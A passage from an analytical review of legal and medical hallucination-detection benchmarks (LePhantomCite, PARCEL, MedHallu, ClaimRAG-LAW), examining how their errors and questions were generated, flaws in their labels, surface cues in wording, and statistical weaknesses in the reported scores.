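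The benchmark therefore partly measures access to records. A system with a Westlaw subscription could have settled many of these cases directly. But missing cases seem to explain only a small part of the low precision. The 132 citations accounted for 33 of GPT-5's roughly 385 false alarms and 87 of Gemini's roughly 1,000. The true share of false alarms caused by missing cases may be somewhat larger, because a system that can't find a case may also flag the quotation or rule attached to it.

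LePhantomCite plants no errors in these citations, so a system could accept every citation missing from CourtListener without lowering its score. Such a system might miss errors like one in a real filing that Liu and colleagues use to illustrate mismatched names. In that filing, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a Westlaw number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.

Access matters more for pincites, because free copies of decisions often lack the official page numbers. About a fifth of the decisions the systems retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. If pincites did not count, recall would rise from 63% to about 75% for Claude Code and from 84% to about 91% for GPT-5.

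Even so, missing page numbers are probably not the whole explanation. In a draft from May 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that GPT-5 caught only 18.2% of incorrect pincites. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson attributed this to access to information rather than the model's ability in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* By October, GPT-5's recall on pincites had risen to 52.8%, although free databases are unlikely to have improved that much in five months. GPT-5 may have searched better, or flagged more pages that it couldn't confirm, since its overall precision fell from 47.6% to 40.8%. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), which tests whether the cited page of a real case supports a claim, also found that models accept citations to the right case but the wrong page.

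Commercial databases are more complete, but they can also contain errors. In 2023, the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached an AI-invented case to his ruling as an exhibit. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis initially included the full text of the fake case and added links to its citations. They removed the text within a few days.

### Errors in the clean briefs

When Liu and colleagues examined GPT-5's false alarms, they judged 17 to be real mistakes in the original briefs, which they had assumed contained no mistakes like the ones they planted. One brief cited 216 F.3d 659 instead of 276 F.3d 659, and another cited *Fuentes v. Shervin* instead of *Fuentes v. Shevin*. The researchers added the 17 mistakes to the answer key. They also marked about 20 doubtful passages as optional, so a system gains credit for flagging them but loses nothing for missing them.

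At least one of the 17 may be a planted error whose label got lost, not a lawyer's mistake. A brief in *Gametek v. Zynga* misquotes "so abstract and sweeping" as "so theoretical and broad". Lawyers seldom misquote by replacing each adjective with a synonym, but Qwen3-32B made its planted misquotes this way.

To make the corrections, the researchers checked only GPT-5's false alarms about non-existent citations, mismatched names or misquotes. Any mistakes that GPT-5 did not flag still count as correct text, so a better system would lose precision by finding them.

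Liu and colleagues also seem to have applied the corrections unevenly in the published scores. The recall rates by type fit a total of 331 errors for Claude Code but only 314 for GPT-5, a difference of exactly 17. They probably scored GPT-5 against labels without the typos, which would count some of its correct flags as false alarms. Including the typos would raise GPT-5's F1 by two or three points at most, so Claude Code would still be well ahead.

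The effect on mismatched names could be larger. Claude Code caught 57 of 68, but about 11 of the 68 seem to be typos in the original briefs, so it may have caught every planted mismatch and missed only small slips such as "Shervin".

### Planted errors and natural ones

When researchers plant errors, they know where each one is and can choose how many of each type to include. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which introduces another benchmark with planted errors, notes that natural hallucinations are fairly rare, hard to predict and expensive to label, and that they vary between models.

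LePhantomCite has the same drawback as MedHalu because its errors reflect the method that produced them, and Belikova and Rykov warn that success on such errors does not necessarily carry over to natural ones. The non-existent citations are probably easier to spot than real fabrications, but the misquotes are probably harder to spot than real ones because they change only a few words and keep the meaning. The invented sentence attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO*, by contrast, appears nowhere in the decision.

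Each altered citation also contains only one type of error, but a chatbot can attach an invented quotation to an invented case. *OptArgus* (2026), a study of errors in mathematical optimisation models written by AI, notes that natural outputs may contain several interacting errors. This might make natural errors easier to catch for a checker that only has to flag a faulty citation, since it needs to detect only one of them.

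There is some evidence that skill at finding planted errors transfers to real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, trained a detector only on planted errors and tested it on 1,161 real reviews. The detector found all 20 genuine hallucinations, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%, which probably means about 250 false alarms. Twenty errors are also too few for a precise estimate of recall.

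LePhantomCite could provide more direct evidence by reporting recall separately for its 258 natural misrepresentations and its about 158 planted ones. This would show which kind the systems find more easily. The comparison would be imperfect because the natural errors come from old models and have their own format, but it would require no new labels.

Liu and colleagues say that their results may not fully generalise to real filings, and they encourage others to add natural examples. They call the benchmark "a controlled lower bound on verification difficulty". This is doubtful for single errors, because the misquotes are so subtle, but probably right for whole documents. The passages contain a median of two citations, while the longest brief they collected has 193 pages and over 1,000 citations. If GPT-5 raised false alarms at the same rate per citation as in the test, it would raise nearly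 300 on that brief.

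## PARCEL and MedHallu: false statements written by a model

LePhantomCite alters real briefs, but in PARCEL and MedHallu, two other detector benchmarks, a model wrote the false statements from scratch. Both benchmarks label each statement by the instruction the model received, so a claim is recorded as false if the researchers asked for a false one. This makes thousands of items easy to produce, but a label can be wrong if the model did not follow the instruction exactly.

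### How PARCEL's claims were written

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, built PARCEL around parentheticals, the short explanations that lawyers put in brackets after a citation. One of their examples is "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense". The benchmark gives a system a court decision and a parenthetical about it. The system must classify the parenthetical's claim as supported by the decision, refuted by it, or "not found" if the decision contains too little information to tell.

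The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to extract over 700 parentheticals from 85 briefs filed in the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. They dropped direct quotations and, with help from an LLM judge, removed claims that needed only simple fact-matching. The remaining 180 parentheticals served as style examples for the next step.

Lawyers nearly always cite a case because it supports their argument, so their parentheticals would have supplied very few false claims. The researchers therefore had a model write up to ten supported claims about each of 85 of the court's decisions from 2024 and 2025, 849 in total. The model then used these and the full decisions to produce about 1,700 refuted claims and 850 not-found claims, which brought the benchmark to 3,396 items. The researchers left out decisions that triggered the model's safety filters, such as those with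 detailed accounts of homicide or sexual violence, so some of the most serious criminal appeals are missing.

The model used four strategies for refuted claims and three for not-found claims. The examples below are invented variations on the claim about terroristic threats. The last column shows how often, on average, the seven tested models chose the right label.

| Strategy | Label | Example | Accuracy |
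|---|---|---|---|
| **Entity swap** | Refuted | Holding that *harassment*, which the decision mentions elsewhere, is a bail-qualifying offence | 91% |
| **Logic reversal** | Refuted | Holding that a terroristic threat is *not* a bail-qualifying offence | 96% |
| **Scope contradiction** | Refuted | Holding that it qualifies *only if someone was injured* | 97% |
| **Authority swap** | Refuted | Attributing the majority's holding to the *dissent* | 86% |
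| **Phantom citation** | Not found | *Following People v. Doe*, a case the decision never mentions | 72% |
| **Unaddressed argument** | Not found | *Declining to address a free-speech defence* that the decision never discusses | 80% |
| **Missing detail** | Not found | Adding that the judge had set bail at *$50,000*, when the decision gives no amount | 81% |

The line between "refuted" and "not found" is not always clear. If a decision never mentions *People v. Doe*, the claim that it follows *People v. Doe* is arguably false, and the full text of the decision is the evidence. If the decision omits the bail amount, however, the claim that bail was $50,000 could still be true. An unaddressed argument is harder still to classify, because a court that never mentions a defence has, in a loose sense, declined to address it.

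### Who checked the labels

The paper does not describe any check of the labels by a lawyer. Demir and Canbaz inspected the extracted parentheticals by hand and, after testing seven models, examined the 27 claims that at least six of them got wrong. They present the tests as the validation of the dataset.

The test results are some evidence that most of the labels are right. At least five of the seven models agreed with the label on 91.5% of the claims, which would be very unlikely if many labels were wrong. But models can misread a text in the same way, and one of them may have been tested on claims it wrote. The paper names Gemini 3 Flash Preview as the model that extracted the parentheticals but does not separately name the model that wrote the claims. If Gemini also wrote the claims, that may help explain why it had the highest score.

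Other projects have checked their machine-written items more directly. For *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a general multilingual benchmark, two native speakers compared each edited text with the original without seeing the intended label. They agreed well (kappa 0.83), and the researchers removed items where the edit had not produced a hallucination. In law, *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) had experts review contradictions that a model had put into contracts. Models also wrote the 6,294 legal claims in *CaseFacts* (2026), but based them on case summaries by experts. That benchmark has a separate label for law that a court has since overruled.

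### How models scored on PARCEL

Each model received the full decision and one claim.

| Model | Accuracy | Refuted claims accepted as supported | Not-found claims accepted as supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash Preview** | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| **Kimi K2 Thinking** | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| **GLM-4.7** | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
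| **gpt-oss-120b** | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Across all seven models, 15.4% of not-found claims were accepted as supported, compared with 4.3% of refuted claims. Demir and Canbaz conclude that models find it harder to notice missing support than a contradiction. This is true of every model in the table, but Llama accounts for much of the gap. The other six accepted 9.9% of not-found claims on average, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview did almost equally well on both kinds.

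Llama's results are also the main reason phantom citations look especially difficult, since it recognised them only 24% of the time. Without Llama, average accuracy on phantom citations is about 83%, close to the 84% for unaddressed arguments and 86% for authority swaps.

### "Leaving the scene of a personal injury accident"

One of the 27 hardest claims describes the case as an appeal against a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision upholds a finding that the defendant violated Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a), but identifies the offense only by that number. Although the section covers drivers who leave after an accident that injured someone, PARCEL's label for the claim is "not found" because the decision contains neither "leaving the scene" nor "personal injury". Most of the models answered "supported".

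Demir and Canbaz accept that the claim is legally accurate, but they count the models' answer as an error. They call the error "knowledge leakage", meaning that the models relied on what they had learned in training instead of the text they were given. In their view, a legally correct claim is still a hallucination if the cited authority does not support it.

That principle is sound, and Magesh and colleagues applied it to the same-sex marriage claim that cited *Miranda*. But *Miranda* has nothing to do with marriage, whereas this decision identifies the exact offence by its number. A lawyer who looked up § 600 would reasonably call the claim supported. Lawyers write parentheticals to tell busy readers what a case is about, so few would write "§ 600 (2) (a)" when they could name the offence.

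The paper's definition allows the lawyer's reading. A claim is supported if the decision gives "sufficient evidence" that the claim represents it accurately, and a statute number is good evidence to anyone who can look it up. The researchers also describe their prompt as minimal and expect models to use "implicit legal reasoning". If the prompt did not forbid outside knowledge of the statute, the models had no basis for ignoring it.

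This item therefore seems to measure a disputed labelling rule more than a model's error. The strict rule is still useful, because a checker that fills gaps from memory may also accept a plausible claim that the decision doesn't support. But under this rule, a model can lose marks for knowing what a statute says.

Demir and Canbaz report that the pattern recurs among the 27 claims, but they don't say how often. Even if all 27 labels were wrong, each model's accuracy would change by at most 0.8 percentage points. The share of the best models' errors affected could be much larger. Gemini 3 Flash Preview accepted only about 31 not-found claims, so if ten of those had disputed labels, they would make up about a third of these errors. Lawyers could settle the matter by labelling the hard claims without seeing the intended answers, under a written rule about whether they may consult the laws a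 decision cites.

### How MedHallu generates and filters wrong answers

MedHallu has 10,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a hallucinated one. (MedHalu, with one "l", is the smaller set, in which GPT-3.5 wrote the wrong answers.) Pandit and colleagues took the questions and correct answers from PubMedQA, a dataset built from biomedical research abstracts. Experts had labelled 1,000 of these questions, and software had labelled the other 9,000.

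For the question "What is the primary cause of Type 1 Diabetes?", the correct answer is that the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. The procedure for producing a wrong answer has five steps:

1. **Writing.** Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, receives the question, the background text and the correct answer. It chooses one of four kinds of error and writes a wrong answer of about the same length, such as "a viral infection that specifically targets the pancreas".
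2. **Fooling other models.** GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B each see both answers, without the background text, and choose the more accurate one. The wrong answer passes if it fools at least one of them.
3. **Comparing meanings.** Another model checks whether each answer implies the other. If both do, they mean the same thing, and the wrong answer fails.
4. **Trying again.** If an answer fails, GPT-4o mini suggests improvements and Qwen2.5-14B rewrites it. Each question gets up to five attempts.
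5. **Falling back.** If every attempt fails, the procedure keeps the one most similar to the correct answer.

The number of models fooled in step 2 sets the difficulty. An answer that fools one model is "easy", one that fools two is "medium", and one that fools all three is "hard". Answers kept in step 5 are also "easy".

No step checks directly that the wrong answer is false. Step 3 shows only that it differs from the correct answer, and two different answers can both be true. Step 2 may make this problem worse, because a model can choose the generated answer either because it is more convincing or because it is right. Mislabelled items are therefore likely to collect in the "hard" group. Step 5 has a similar weakness, because it keeps the attempt closest to the correct answer, even though an attempt may have failed because it meant the same as that answer.

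Pandit and colleagues describe their method as needing minimal human intervention, and they report no check of the generated answers by clinicians. One of their "hard" items, which asks whether visual loss from amblyopia ("lazy eye") is permanent, shows why a check would help. The correct answer, based on one study, is that older patients who lose sight in the good eye can recover some vision in the weak one. The "hallucinated" answer is that the loss is permanent without treatment in childhood. The study contradicts this, so the label is defensible, but the answer is also close to what many doctors learned, and a model without the study has little basis for labeling it invented.

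### Three quarters of the errors are of one kind

Pandit and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B wrote better wrong answers when it could choose the kind of error itself. It chose very unevenly.

| Kind of error | Items | Share | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misinterpretation of the question** | 7,600 | 76.0% | Asked whether vitamin C helps patients with sepsis survive, the answer says that it is water-soluble |
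| **Incomplete information** | 1,222 | 12.2% | Asked how penicillin treats strep throat, the answer says that it kills bacteria |
| **Wrong mechanism** | 1,129 | 11.3% | Aspirin reduces inflammation by blocking calcium channels |
| **Fabricated evidence** | 49 | 0.5% | Trials of "gold-infused synthetic grafts" had a 99.7% success rate |

Detecting fabricated evidence hardly affects the overall score. A detector that missed all 49 invented studies would lose less than half a percentage point of recall, although invented studies are what many people mean by hallucination. The benchmark also cannot measure this skill well separately, because a detection rate based on 49 items has a margin of error of about 13 points.

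The skew makes little difference for Qwen2-7B, the one model whose accuracy Pandit and colleagues chart by category. It was right on 64% of misinterpretations, 54% of incomplete answers, 70% of wrong mechanisms and 69% of fabrications, so its overall accuracy would be about 64% whether or not the four categories counted equally. But a detector that was good at spotting irrelevant answers and poor at everything else would still get a respectable overall score.

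The category names are not fully reliable either. In another of the paper's examples, a study found that routine blood tests do not distinguish alcoholic from non-alcoholic liver inflammation. The generated answer, that they help considerably in telling types of the disease apart, plainly contradicts this finding but is labelled "misinterpretation of the question". The true share of irrelevant answers could therefore be well below 76%. By contrast, the statements in the vitamin C and penicillin examples are both true, and they count as hallucinations only because MedHallu's definition includes irrelevant or incomplete answers.

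### Clues in the wording

Machine-written answers can also differ in form from the correct ones. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the 1,000 MedHallu items with expert-annotated questions and found 510 with answers that make sense only as a report of a particular study. One correct answer, to a question about the leaves of the lace plant, begins "This is the first report of mitochondria and chloroplasts moving". More than 85% of the hallucinated answers don't refer to a study in this way.

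A detector could use this difference without any medical knowledge. If 51% of correct answers and 15% of hallucinated ones refer to a study, a rule that flags every answer with no such reference would be right 68% of the time and have an F1 of about 0.73. Farrow and colleagues excluded the 510 items from their own experiments for this reason.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, also found that an answer's wording helps predict its label. They measured how many words the hallucinated and correct answers share, and this comparison reached an AUROC of 0.71 on MedHallu. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result is weaker evidence because a real detector would not have the correct answer to compare with. The paper also wrongly names GPT-4 as the model that wrote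 MedHallu's answers.

Pandit and colleagues did remove one obvious clue by keeping the two answers similar in length. *ToolHACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, shows how strong such clues can be. In one class of hallucination, 99.0% of the generated answers ended with a phrase beginning "Would you like", and length alone was enough to identify two other classes. The ToolHACE researchers replaced the phrase. To fix the length problem, they kept the same answer and changed the source material so that the answer became correct. The same text then appeared under both labels, so its form no longer revealed the label. Someone could apply this method to MedHallu by rewriting abstracts to support some of the wrong answers.

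### Scores on MedHallu

Pandit and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, with and without the background text from the abstract. The table gives F1 for some of them. The last row is added for comparison and assumes that half of the answers are hallucinated.

| Model | No abstract: all | No abstract: hard | With abstract: all | With abstract: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.737 | 0.625 | 0.877 | 0.811 |
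| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 0.619 | 0.483 | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 0.607 | 0.446 | 0.841 | 0.761 |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 0.515 | 0.347 | 0.838 | 0.758 |
| **UltraMedical 8B** | 0.619 | 0.524 | 0.773 | 0.718 |
| **Flagging every answer** | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Without the abstract, only GPT-4o among the 14 models had a higher F1 score than flagging every answer would give. The others may still have had some ability to tell the answers apart. Most of them flagged too few answers, and missed hallucinations lower F1 heavily when half of the answers are hallucinated.

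Many of the questions are about the result of a single study, which even a good doctor might not know. When models have the abstract, they can compare the answer with its source, and all but one of them did better this way. The settings with and without the abstract therefore test different abilities, and a MedHallu score is hard to interpret unless readers know which one the testers used.

GPT-4o mini and Gemma 2 9B were also used to select the items. The procedure kept wrong answers that these models or Qwen2.5-7B had classified as correct, so all three should score lower than they would on a fresh set. This may partly explain why the small Qwen2.5-3B scored higher than Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B, a result that Pandit and colleagues present as surprising. Qwen2.5-3B's precision was also only 0.495, so its flags were no better than chance.

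Newer studies use different methods. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a safety system for medical chatbots, reached an F1 of 0.785 on 200 MedHallu samples and was weaker on subtle errors. Farrow and colleagues had models score both answers in the 490 remaining pairs against lists of marking criteria. With detailed criteria written by another model that had access to the abstract, the correct answer scored higher in about 79% of hard pairs, counting ties as half. The figure fell to 66% when the team removed the criteria that check specific facts.

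### When clinicians reviewed machine-written errors

Farrow and colleagues also used models to plant errors in answers to questions from HealthBench, and they had clinicians review a sample. The 12 reviewers included doctors, medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist. Each of 117 altered answers went to two reviewers, who saw the change highlighted and judged whether it could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They said yes in 80.3% of reviews, and the two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the answers.

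Reviewers' judgments depended heavily on the kind of error. All reviewers thought wrong doses mattered. For fabricated evidence, only half of the reviews judged that the error mattered, and the two reviewers agreed on just two of nine answers. In one of the nine, a model had invented a registry of 15,000 hair transplants to support a correct graft survival rate. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the patient's care, but a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent to treatment.

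## ClaimRAG-LAW: questions generated from statutes and approved by a lawyer

*Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) introduces ClaimRAG-LAW, an answering benchmark for legal RAG systems, which search a body of law and answer from the passages they find. It has 317 question-answer pairs, 149 in English about the GDPR and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers from the text of the law, and one lawyer then decided which pairs to keep. LegalHalBench, by contrast, took most of its questions from a law firm's clients.

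In August 2026, three months after publishing the benchmark, Das and colleagues reported how six of the same systems did on 142 questions that a legal expert had written by hand. The comparison gives some idea of how much a system's score depends on who wrote the questions.

### From a passage of law to a question

Software split each law into passages of about 1,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-4 then judged whether a passage contained enough explicit and unambiguous information for a question of a given category. If so, it wrote a question, an answer meant to be based only on the passage, and an explanation. This produced 165 question-answer pairs.

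For another 204 pairs, GPT-4 received long runs of neighbouring passages and had to write questions that no single passage could answer. The paper names gpt-4-0613 as the model, but that version could read only about 8,000 tokens at once. The runs were up to 100,000 tokens long, so a later version of GPT-4 probably wrote these questions.

The final set has four categories of question:

| Category | What the answer requires | GDPR | Civil code | Total |
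|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General research** | Explaining or combining legal rules | 131 | 137 | 268 |
| **Factual recall** | A detail such as a date or a citation | 9 | 24 | 33 |
| **False premise** | Correcting a wrong assumption | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| **Jurisdiction or time** | Knowing where or when a rule applies | 1 | 2 | 3 |

One false-premise question asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, so a good answer has to reject the question's assumption.

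### What one lawyer approved

The reviewer, called "Jo" in the paper, has a PhD in law and works in both French and English. Jo checked whether each question made legal sense and was understandable, corrected its category where necessary, and judged the answer. The final 317 pairs are 86% of the 369 that GPT-4 wrote. Jo approved 152 of the 165 answers based on a single passage (92%). If all of those are in the final set, 165 of the 204 harder pairs (81%) were kept.

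Jo spent 55 hours on these pairs and on 968 extracted claims, or about two and a half minutes per item. Das and colleagues trained Jo with written guidelines and a pilot round, but they acknowledge that they could not measure inter-annotator agreement because Jo was the only reviewer.

Jo also recorded what type of user would be likely to ask each question, assigning 55 to citizens, 106 to civil officers with some legal knowledge, and 156 to legal experts. The August paper concludes that questions from non-experts are particularly challenging, but GPT-4 wrote the questions and a lawyer guessed who might ask them. The pattern also varies by system. On the civil code, one system built on a small Llama model hallucinated in 80.0% of answers to "citizen" questions and 26.2% of answers to "expert" ones, while the rates for one GPT-5 system were 2.9% and 11.7%.

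### The 968 claims

Das and colleagues used RefChecker to extract 968 claims from the 152 approved single-passage answers. The tool reduces sentences to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Article 1 – aims to protect – natural persons". Jo accepted 838 of the claims (86.6%).

Jo accepted a claim if it had all its parts and made sense, whether or not it was true, so this percentage does not measure factual accuracy. The paper also gives a much higher figure for the same step, about 98% for each law, based on 851 claims instead of 968. It does not explain what happened to the other 117.

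Jo then compared the 838 accepted claims with the passages GPT-4 had used, and found that the passages supported 579, contradicted 31 and did not settle the other 228. So 31% of the claims in approved reference answers lacked support in their source, although GPT-4's instructions required full support. Some of these claims may be true because of another part of the law, and others may have lost a condition when RefChecker shortened the sentence. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer who reads an answer as a whole can miss problems that a claim-by-claim check would catch.

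### The same systems on a lawyer's questions

Each system combines a search method with a model. BM25 favours passages that share words with the question, while E5 uses a language model to find passages with a similar meaning. Each supplies the model with ten chunks of 600 tokens. The table shows the share of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

| System | GDPR: generated | GDPR: expert | Civil code: generated | Civil code: expert |
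|---|---|---|---|---|
| **BM25 + GPT-5** | 20.1% | 22.5% | 8.3% | 33.8% |
| **BM25 + GPT-4** | 30.9% | 18.3% | 15.5% | 9.9% |
| **BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B** | 29.5% | 42.3% | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| **E5 + GPT-5** | 36.2% | 18.3% | 22.0% | 25.4% |
| **E5 + GPT-4** | 20.1% | 4.2% | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| **E5 + Llama 3.1 8B** | 48.3% | 25.4% | 32.1% | 33.8% |

BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest rate on the generated civil-code questions but tied for the second highest on the expert's questions. The rate for BM25 with GPT-4 fell from 15.5% on the generated questions to 9.9% on the expert's.

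Das and colleagues conclude that "the consistency of the system rankings across both legal corpora" suggests their findings are not specific to the benchmark. The table supports this only weakly. The Spearman correlation between the system rankings on the generated questions and those on the expert questions is 0.55 for the civil code and 0.26 for the GDPR.

The statement may instead refer to agreement between the rankings for the two laws. On the expert's questions, the GDPR and civil-code rankings are almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. But this doesn't show that the generated questions would have produced the same ranking.

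With six systems, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The values of 0.55 and 0.26 could therefore come from unrelated rankings, but also from rankings that would agree fairly well if the researchers had tested more systems.

Individual rates are also imprecise because the expert wrote 71 questions for each law. A rate of about 30% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The fall from 15.5% to 9.9% for BM25 with GPT-4 could easily be due to chance. For BM25 with GPT-5, the rate of bad answers rose from 8.3% (14 of 168) to 33.8% (24 of 71), which is much too large a change to be due to chance.

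Some broader patterns hold up. On the expert's questions, BM25 with Llama had the highest rate for both laws. E5 with Llama had the second highest, though BM25 with GPT-5 tied it on the civil code. With E5 as the search method, GPT-4 came first, GPT-5 second and Llama last in all four columns. But someone using the benchmark to choose the best system for the civil code would have picked BM25 with GPT-5, and the results on the expert's questions suggest that this would have been a mistake.

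The paper does not specify whether the expert was Jo, who wrote the reference answers to the 142 questions, or what instructions the expert received. Both details affect the comparison.

### Why generated questions suit their source

GPT-4 generated a question from a text only if it classified the text as containing a clear answer. This filter removes much of what makes legal questions difficult, such as gaps in the law, vague terms, and rules that depend on court decisions or official guidance.

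An invented example shows the difference. Article 33 of the GDPR requires companies to report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible. A model given the article might generate the question, "Within how many hours should a controller notify the supervisory authority of a personal data breach?" The answer is in the article, and the question repeats several of its words. A lawyer might ask, "Our payroll provider was hacked on Friday but only told us on Monday. When did our 72 hours start?" The article does not define when a company becomes "aware". The answer is in guidance from European regulators, which a system that searches only the GDPR will not find.

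A RAG system is more likely to hallucinate on the lawyer's question because the text does not fully answer it. The system must either indicate this or fill the gap from memory, and a benchmark made up of questions like the first one hardly tests which it does.

Kucia and Gawlik (2026) measured this difference outside law in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, comparing 1,851 generated questions for a Polish university's chatbot with 322 questions from its students. Every generated question had a source page, but 49% of the students' questions had no single page that could answer them. Some needed live data or personal details, and others were too ambiguous. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words, compared with 15.7 for the generated ones.

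Keyword search also looked more useful on the generated questions than on the students' questions. When Kucia and Gawlik added BM25, a keyword method, to a search by meaning, the share of generated questions with the right page in the top five results rose from 85% to 90%. For the students' questions, it fell slightly, from 54.5% to 52.7%.

Something similar may have happened in ClaimRAG-LAW. On the generated questions, BM25 beat E5 in three of the six comparisons that used the same model and the same law. On the expert's questions, E5 had the lower hallucination rate in all six, though in one the difference was a single answer. The expert may have used fewer of the statute's own words, which would hurt a keyword search like BM25 most. The published results can't confirm this because they include no retrieval scores for the expert's questions.

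Generated questions have some use for ranking systems. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) compared generated and human questions on four datasets. Search settings, such as the number of passages retrieved, ranked in a similar order with both kinds of question. The rankings of which model wrote the best answers often differed, and some were partly reversed. The researchers suspect that the generated questions posed a different task and that their style favoured certain models.

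Das and colleagues likewise warn that GPT-4's questions might favour GPT models. There is no sign that GPT-4 itself benefited, because its answer-level rate was lower on the expert's questions than on the ones it wrote, with both search methods and both laws. This is only weak evidence against a bias, since all the systems also gave shorter answers to the expert's questions.

### Five questions in a category

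The civil-code part of the benchmark has only five false-premise questions, so one answer changes a system's hallucination rate by 20 percentage points. BM25 with Mixtral, an open model that the August comparison left out, hallucinated on all five. Its published rate is therefore 100%, but five out of five is compatible with any true rate above about 48%.

BM25 with GPT-5 hallucinated on none of the five questions, but five are too few to establish this as a strength. On the 31 false-premise questions the expert wrote about the civil code, the same system hallucinated in 32.3% of its answers. A system with that true rate would still answer five questions without a hallucination about one time in seven.

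Small categories can also give the wrong impression of which questions are hard. The generated GDPR questions include only eight with false premises, and the six systems hallucinated in 23% of their answers to those, compared with 32% of their answers to general questions. On the expert's GDPR questions, which include 26 with false premises, the order was reversed, with rates of 29% for false-premise questions and 19% for general ones. Das and colleagues describe the results for the small categories as preliminary.

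In total, 57 of the expert's 142 questions (40%) have a false premise, compared with 4% in the benchmark. This might seem to explain why BM25 with GPT-5 did so much worse on the civil code, but its rate rose in every category:

| Category (civil code) | Generated questions | Expert's questions |
|---|---|---|
| **General research** | 14 of 137 (10.2%) | 8 of 26 (30.8%) |
| **Factual recall** | 0 of 24 (0%) | 4 of 7 (57.1%) |
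| **False premise** | 0 of 5 (0%) | 10 of 31 (32.3%) |

Even if the expert had written the same mix of questions as GPT-4 did, the system's overall rate would have been about 35%. The questions within each category must have been harder for the system, or its answers must have been scored differently.

### When claims and answers disagree

Claim-level and answer-level rates can move in opposite directions, as they did for BM25 with GPT-4 on the GDPR:

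| | Generated questions | Expert's questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Claims per answer** | 13.5 | 3.8 |
| **Hallucinated claims** | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| **Answers with a hallucination** | 30.9% | 18.3% |

Its claims were twice as likely to be hallucinated on the expert's questions, but fewer of its answers contained a hallucination because they were much shorter. All six systems gave shorter answers to the expert's questions on both laws. The claim-level rate was higher on the expert's questions in eight of the 12 combinations of system and law, while the answer-level rate was lower in seven. Whether the expert's questions were harder therefore depends on which rate is used.

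The answer-level rate is probably more relevant to a person who acts on a whole answer, but an answer with one bad claim raises it as much as an answer with nine. Most hallucinated answers to the generated questions had only one bad claim, though one answer from E5 with GPT-5 had nine.

### A strict rate that exceeds the broader one

At the answer level, the August paper's "strict" rate is higher than its broader rate in 10 of the 28 pairs. This should never happen, because the strict rate counts only contradicted claims, while the broader rate is supposed to include unsupported claims too. On the expert's GDPR questions, E5 with GPT-4 has a broader rate of 4.2% (3 answers) and a strict rate of 18.3% (13 answers), so at least ten answers must have contained a "contradicted" claim but no "hallucinated" one.

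The likely explanation is that the two rates compare claims with different texts. The broader rate comes from a framework that Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *RAGChecker*. In that framework, a claim is a hallucination only if it fails two tests:

Hallucination rate = claims supported by neither the reference answer nor any retrieved chunk / all claims

The August paper describes the rate differently, but its claim-level figures for this metric are identical to the May paper's for all eight systems and both laws. For the strict rate, the August paper cites Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), whose *RefChecker* labels a claim as supported, contradicted or neutral against a given reference. If the strict rate uses only the reference answer, it will include claims that contradict that answer but are supported by a retrieved chunk. The broader rate excludes those claims.

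Suppose a question asks at what age a child can consent to an online service using their personal data, and the reference answer gives only the GDPR's default age of 16. A model adds that member states may lower the age to 13, which is true under Article 8. A checker might decide that "13" contradicts the reference answer. The claim would then count towards the strict rate but not the broader one, because the retrieved text of Article 8 supports it.

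The strict rate could also use only the retrieved chunks, and would then count claims that the reference answer supports. Neither paper gives the exact formula, so it is unclear which text the strict rate uses. But if both rates had applied the same test to the same texts, the strict rate could not have been higher.

This affects two of the paper's conclusions. Das and colleagues treat the gap between the two rates as the share of claims that are merely unsupported, which is valid only if both rates use the same text. They also conclude that GPT-5 avoids severe hallucinations better than GPT-4, because its strict rates are lower on the expert's questions. If the strict rate uses the reference answer, GPT-5 may simply have disagreed with that answer less often.

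The broader rate is also lenient. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the generated GDPR questions, the reference answers supported 49.6% of claims, the retrieved chunks supported another 48.9%, and the remaining 1.5% counted as hallucinations. Many of the claims supported only by the chunks are probably true details that a shorter reference answer left out, but some could quote a real rule and apply it to the wrong situation.

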